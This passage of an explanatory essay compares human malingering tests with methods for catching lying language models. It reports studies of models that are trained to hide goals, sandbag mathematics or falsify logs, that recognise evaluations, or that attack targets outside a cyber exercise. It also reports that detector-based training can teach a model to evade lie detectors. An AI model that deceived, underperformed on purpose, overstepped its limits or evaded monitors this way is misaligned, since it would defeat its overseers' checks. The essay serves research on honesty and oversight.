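Simulation studies of people have the same weakness. In the Italian prisons, most measures that detected instructed fakers did not work on suspected malingerers. A detector built on instructed liars may learn the effects of the instruction as well as the effects of lying. A model prompted to lie can refer back to that instruction as it produces each word, whereas a model trained to lie has no such instruction in its prompt.

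The labels may also be wrong. A model that has learned to say the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. Training may instead have changed its belief or taught it a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare such a reflex to the whining of a dog that asks to be let out and then plays in the garden. Its owner wrongly believes it needed the toilet, but the dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. One test is to change what the owner believes and see whether the dog stops whining.

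Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models trained to deceive or hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For their own models, they kept only denials in which the reasoning trace clearly showed the hidden belief. They also asked new questions that didn't mention the belief but to which it was relevant. The models that had been assigned a gender acted on it in 60 percent of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78 percent for Qwen 3.6. On 94 percent of new problems, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.

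This is better evidence than most earlier work provides, but the test favoured the judge, which read the same reasoning traces that the researchers had used to select the lies. The test would have missed lies from a model that kept its belief out of both its reasoning trace and its answers. This problem is hard to avoid. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies that some method can detect.

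Testing models on falsehoods that researchers didn't create would be closer to a known-groups design. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that make false statements about politically sensitive subjects because of how their developers trained them. Researchers must still show that such a model represents the facts it denies.

### A stronger probe

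In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much better results on seven of Cooney's trained models. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds. Their most flexible probe, which reads six layers and every token of the last exchange, had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe, which reads one layer at one token.

The comparison isn't exact, because the two teams used different questions and different honest answers. The newer probe was also tested with the reasoning trace in context, and for every lie, that trace revealed the hidden goal. When Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the trace and asked "Did you respond truthfully?", the median AUROC across eight models was 0.91. At a false-positive rate of about 2 percent, the probe caught a median of 40 percent of lies. The model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" caught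 39 percent, so on these lies the activations added little to those probabilities.

In the eighth model, a probe can reveal more than the conversation does. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free service. When the model denied promoting Bird Labs, the probe flagged 94 percent of its denials to business customers and 2 percent of its denials to free users. The probe rarely flagged the model when it truthfully denied other goals to business customers, so it wasn't just detecting the type of customer.

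The probe did much worse on the model that underperforms in mathematics. Its AUROC was 0.63, and it caught 5 percent of the lies. When the conversation already contained an example of the model's deliberate mistakes, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, without the example, the model may not believe that it has the hidden goal. That is possible, but the same explanation could be used to excuse any probe's failure. A second method, in which a specially trained model answers questions about another model's activations, reached an AUROC of 0.80 without the example, so the activations contained some evidence that the probe had missed.

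### Liars' Bench and new kinds of lies

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, also combines prompted and trained lies. Cooney and colleagues report that both the Apollo type of probe and the unrelated questions had balanced accuracies near chance in many of its settings. But some of its labels are doubtful. In one setting, a model answers questions about hazardous subjects. A wrong answer to a user with harmful aims counts as a lie if the model answered correctly under harmless wordings. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for one tested model, and it disagreed with the key on 34 percent of the supposed lies and 13 percent of the honest answers.

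A contest in July 2026 used Liars' Bench's definition of a lie, which leaves out motive. EleutherAI, a research group that took part, reports average balanced accuracies of 0.51 for unrelated questions, 0.50 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.68 for a simple judge. Its best entries scored 0.83 without access to activations and 0.89 with it. Both relied mainly on a judge that checked the model's claims against its own knowledge.

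EleutherAI then tested how such a judge can tell a lie from ignorance. It chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly in all five attempts and 60 that it had got wrong every time. It paired all 120 with the same reply, in which the model apologised and said it didn't know. Three judges still separated the false denials from the true ones, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking whether a judge could answer the question correctly separated them better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Language models learn from similar text, so a judge can guess what another model knows. Such guesses help with trivia, but would not reveal a goal or private fact that only one model has learned.

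Probes had a different weakness. Each of the five that EleutherAI examined after the contest scored honest answers higher than lies on at least one new dataset.

Training a model to judge itself hasn't solved the problem either. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lies included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Untrained models usually did better when asked about another AI's conversation than about their own.

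One of their settings shows why some apparent lies may be errors. The researchers used examples to teach models that a star marks the right option, then put the star beside a wrong one. Models often chose it and gave a plausible justification that never mentioned the star. If the process that writes the explanation has no access to the cause of the choice, the model is giving a mistaken account of itself, and no follow-up question could elicit the true one. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after a review by GPT-5.

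### Training models to confess

Developers can also reward a model for admitting what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model gives its main answer, a system message prompts it to write a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty and completeness. That score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting a violation does not lower that reward.

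In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts were wrong, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model broke its instructions and did not confess was 4.4 percent. This appears to be a share of all answers, not just those that broke instructions. If a model broke its instructions in 20 percent of its answers, a 4.4 percent rate would mean it failed to confess 22 percent of its violations. OpenAI attributes almost all the missing confessions to confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

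In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak grader, which the model could fool, to score both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the exploit was the easiest way to earn the reward. This may not hold when a false claim of compliance is as hard to check as the original answer, because the grader could reward the false claim too.

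A confession can therefore show that a model had information about its own violation, which it would not have if it had made an ordinary error. A missing confession is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to notice an error or may be concealing a lie. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and its results do not show whether a model trained to keep a secret would confess.

Admissions can also be false. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, with 40 questions on each. It admitted to each behaviour in 7 or 8 of the 40 answers, while two Qwen models did so at most once. Researchers need to measure this rate of false admissions before they treat an admission as evidence.

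*Spilling the Beans* (2025) did test hidden objectives. Models trained on 770 examples of admitting factual errors also admitted to objectives they were secretly pursuing, even when instructed not to reveal them. But the objectives came from system prompts, so the results may not extend to objectives a model acquires in training, just as the detectors' results on prompted lies did not.

Confession training also changes the network that gives the ordinary answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an honest persona into a separate set of weights, which stay switched off while the main model answers. Later training could also undo the effects of confession training. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that models' disclosure of their own failures is unstable under reinforcement learning, so developers would need to measure it again after each round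 of training.

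## Do training and test awareness work like coaching?

A detector that works on one version of a model may fail on the next, because developers keep training the model. Psychologists face a milder form of this problem when coaching teaches fakers about the disorder or the test's scales. A language model may have seen both kinds of information before it is tested, since its training text can include descriptions of how a good assistant behaves and published questionnaires with their scoring rules. It may also recognise a test from the prompt, and developers may use a detector's output to reward it during training.

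| Coaching in people | Closest counterpart in a model | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the disorder | Training text about how honest assistants behave | The text may make the model more honest as well as better at seeming so |
| Explanation of the scales | Test items and scoring rules in the training text | The model may have this information without using it in ordinary answers |
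| Warning that fakers get caught | Signs of a test in the prompt | Recognising a test can make a model's behaviour worse |
| Practice with the score shown each time | Training that rewards answers the detector passes | The practice changes the respondent |

Coaching gives people information but doesn't otherwise change them. A coached claimant who is faking illness still knows he is well, and he decides what to do with the advice. Training changes a model's parameters, so the model can learn to evade a detector without having any information about how the detector works. Training can also make a dishonest model honest, which coaching doesn't do for a faker.

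### Tests in the training data

Han measured how well 21 models knew four published questionnaires, which cover the Big Five, values, moral judgement and traits such as narcissism. The models supplied an item's missing key word 39 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 percent of the time. Han also asked the models to choose answers that would produce a given score. GPT-5 missed the target by an average of 0.10 points, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

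Memory doesn't explain all of this. When Han gave the models only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, their reconstructions were on average no closer to the real item than a short definition of the trait was. A model can also infer that agreeing with "I talk a lot" raises an extraversion score without having seen the questionnaire. Han did not test whether this knowledge affects scores when nobody gives the model a target. Models probably don't need exact recall to give flattering answers, because GPT-4 still gave them in Salecha's experiment when the researchers reworded the items.

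Exposure might matter more for validity scales. Few human fakers know which complaints the Fp scale counts, but a model may have read research that lists them. None of Han's four questionnaires was a clinical inventory.

Developers also find benchmark questions in their training data. Anthropic disclosed in a correction to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model on public test questions from ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. The scores it reported came from a semi-private set that it had not used in training.

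Answers can also leak during a test. Anthropic found 11 problems in BrowseComp, a test of web research, that a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had solved in unintended ways. After the company blocked the leaks and reran these problems, the agents still solved eight, and the overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. A few leaked items would matter much more on a short validity scale such as L, where each answer moves the T score by several points.

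### How often do models recognise tests?

Everyone who takes the MMPI, including the people in its norm sample, knows that it is a test. Test awareness is therefore a normal part of personality testing. It is a problem when testing language models, because developers use tests to predict what a model will do in ordinary use. Those predictions may fail if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

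In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use when asked. They collected 413 conversations from tests and 333 from real use, then asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product. A conversation's score was the share of questions on which the model judged it to be a test. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's models, the newest did best.

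These figures are well above chance but still allow many mistakes. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 that mistook 5 percent of real conversations for tests would recognise only about 54 percent of the tests.

The results also depend on the questions and the conversations. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never classed a conversation as a test when asked about its motive, but usually did when asked about its origin. To reduce this problem, Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model. Using the same questions for every model lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. All the models rated conversations with Claude as more realistic than those with GPT or Gemini models, so a benchmark's mix of real conversations can change the ranking. Li and colleagues adjusted some scores for this effect.

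Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which the researchers could not check. A model that hid its ability to recognise tests would score low.

A model's internal activations offer a measure of test awareness that doesn't rely on its answers. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of short prompts, with one prompt in each pair describing a real user and the other an evaluator. In all six openly available models, the probe distinguished real conversations from MASK scenarios with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet a judge found signs of awareness in at most 6.1 percent of any model's 3,000 written replies to MASK prompts, and nearly all of these signs were weak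 or ambiguous.

The probe may have detected something other than recognition of a test. MASK scenarios are often elaborate role-plays, so their style alone could separate them from ordinary conversations. The probe did worse than chance at some layers, and its scores hardly predicted which replies would mention testing. But when the researchers strengthened the evaluation signal during generation, the models they tried this on mentioned testing more often, so the signal was at least somewhat connected to the models' replies.

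The signal was already present in two Olmo models after pretraining, and it separated tests from real use better after supervised fine-tuning. In the larger model, the share of replies with some sign of test awareness rose from 0.9 percent after pretraining to 3.4 percent after fine-tuning and 6.1 percent in the final reasoning version.

Rates are much higher in some tests of recent commercial models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests for deception and sabotage run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In 41.1 percent of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7 percent at the very high setting. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos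 Preview, reports internal signs of possible test awareness in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

Changing a model's test awareness while keeping the task the same gives better evidence than comparing transcripts that do and don't mention a test. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing internal signals associated with test awareness. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and limited effects elsewhere. Ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look somewhat safer than it was. But Anthropic points out that suspicion of a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would arise with real users.

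Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more often than its predecessors, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may assume that nobody can get hurt in a simulated environment. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment that appeared to have internet access. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra's reasoning often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly inferred that the environment was simulated, the test overstated the danger, but the institute could not yet tell whether the inference affected Astra's actions.

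Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that researchers used a tool that translates activations into text to look for signs that the model recognized a test without saying so. In some transcripts, the model internally represented the situation as a test and behaved well. In others, it represented the environment as fake and took unauthorized actions. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic had selected them because they looked concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

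OpenAI tried to make its test harder to recognize by simulating ordinary use. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol produce new final turns. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original conversations. Astra committed 53 percent fewer serious violations than Sol. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model's reasoning showed signs of test awareness, the reduction was about 57 percent. The test awareness visible in Astra's reasoning therefore doesn't explain its better behaviour, although awareness it left unstated might.

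Test results can be hard to use when models often recognise that they are being tested. In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Anthropic made a similar judgement about Claude Haiku 4.5, withholding full results from tests involving blackmail and attempted murder because the model often recognised the scenarios as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

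### Rewarding a model with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a lie detector's output influences training. They generated about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, one truthful reply and one deceptive reply. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children. When a company executive asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful reply describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

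The researchers trained a probe on 5 percent of the examples, then used it to help label the rest. They assumed that human raters prefer a lie they don't notice to the truth, but prefer the truth once the detector has exposed the lie. An undetected lie was therefore worth 2 points, a truthful reply 1 point and a detected lie −1. The probability of preferring the lie was

P(lie preferred) = exp(*R*<sub>lie</sub>) / [exp(*R*<sub>lie</sub>) + exp(*R*<sub>truth</sub>)]

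where each *R* is a reply's points. This gives 73 percent for an undetected lie and 12 percent for a detected one, although the paper puts the second figure at 5 percent.

Cundy and Gleave used these preferences to train Llama models, mainly one with 8 billion parameters, in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the existing pairs of replies. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several new replies to each question, scores them with a reward model trained on the preferences, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. GRPO can therefore reinforce lies that the model generated itself, if they earn a high reward. The table gives three of the results.

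| Training method | Lies caught by the detector used in training | Replies that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose sharply once the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75 percent of lies. With DPO, lying rose gradually and stayed below 25 percent at realistic detector accuracies.

A calculation suggests that the GRPO models had learned to evade the detector. If a model's lies were no harder to detect than those in the original data, a detector that caught a share *t* of them would give an average lie 2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t* points. Lying would earn more than telling the truth only if *t* was below one third. With *t* at 57 percent, an average lie would earn 0.29 points and the truth 1 point, yet the model lied in 93 percent of its replies. It must have learned to tell lies that the detector tended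 to miss, and nearly all its replies scored below the detector's cut-off. Many of these lies still scored higher than truthful replies, so a lower cut-off would have caught some of them but produced more false positives.

GRPO also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which here was largely honest. When the detector caught about 70 percent of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90 percent of replies were undetected lies. When the detector caught about 90 percent of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

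When Cundy and Gleave set the detector's cut-off to flag 0.1 percent of truthful replies, it caught about 68 percent of lies. At 1 percent, it caught about 91 percent. A developer who avoids nearly all false positives may therefore end up training a model to evade the detector, while accepting more of them could produce an honest model.

Current detectors may not be accurate enough outside experiments like this one. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90 percent of lies, but theirs was trained on the same kind of data it was used to check. Hollinsworth's probe typically caught fewer than half of the lies told by models trained to keep secrets. Cundy and Gleave's experiment also used small models and a single dataset, and they designed the rewards to favor undetected lies. The experiment shows that either outcome is possible, but the exact thresholds may not apply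 to larger models.

### Training against covert behaviour

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research studied training intended to stop models from acting covertly, for example by falsifying records or claiming to have finished an impossible task. According to a follow-up by Bronson Schoen, who led the study, and Jenny Nitishinskaya, OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning trace that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, and this recognition affected how often it misbehaved. A fall in covert behaviour after training may therefore reflect better recognition of tests as well as greater honesty.

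The follow-up, Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), traces this reasoning to an earlier stage of o3's training. During reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, o3 went from mentioning such a test in 2 percent of alignment tests to mentioning one in 20.6 percent. This training included no alignment scenarios, so nobody had coached the model about these tests. Reasoning about how a task is scored may have helped it earn rewards.

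The researchers also measured metagaming, a broader category that covers any reasoning about how somebody might score or monitor the model's actions. The table compares o3 late in that stage with the released version, which had also received safety and alignment training.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
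| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| Scoring low on purpose to avoid losing abilities | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The apparent success in the first row has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to keep accurate records, or it may have learned to leave its reasoning about oversight out of the trace. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet distinguish between the two. They warn that training directly against such reasoning could leave it in place but make it harder to detect.

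A reasoning trace can become less informative even without this kind of training. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than earlier models' did, although the company is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning itself.

### Safeguards

Secret or new items protect a test against exposure. The coaching experiments did not compare secret items with published ones, so the case for secrecy in human testing is inferred mainly from how well Fp held up against general advice. Developers already use this safeguard for models. MASK has a private set of scenarios, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a cybersecurity test built from flaws from the previous three months, in case the model had seen older ones in training.

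A model can recognise that it is being tested even when the test items are new. OpenAI wrote some of its alignment tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra could not have trained on those exact tests, but it could still recognise their general style. If a model reasons about grading during a test, OpenAI suggests treating that test much like one the model saw in training.

More realistic tests may make it harder for models to recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI has measured the realism of its simulated coding tasks by having a judge model compare each simulated continuation with the original. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6 percent of the time, while perfect realism would give 50 percent. Personality tests have no close equivalent, since people know when they are filling in a questionnaire.

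Using several different kinds of indicators makes it harder to evade them all in the same way. Psychologists have tested this with coached fakers, and the results depended on how they combined the scores. Anthropic combines behavioural tests, activations and reviews of training data when it assesses a model. Researchers could test whether such a combination resists learned evasion by training a model against one detector and measuring how many of its lies the others catch.

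Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping at least one detector out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the others, but they did not test how well a separate detector would work on their evasive models. Anthropic follows a similar principle with its alignment tests, most of which share no prompts, tools or detailed scenarios with its training.

This separation can break down gradually. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that developers may turn misbehaviour caught in real use into new tests, then improve the model until it passes them. If a developer keeps retraining a model until a separate detector stops flagging it, the detector is shaping the model even though its output was never part of the reward.
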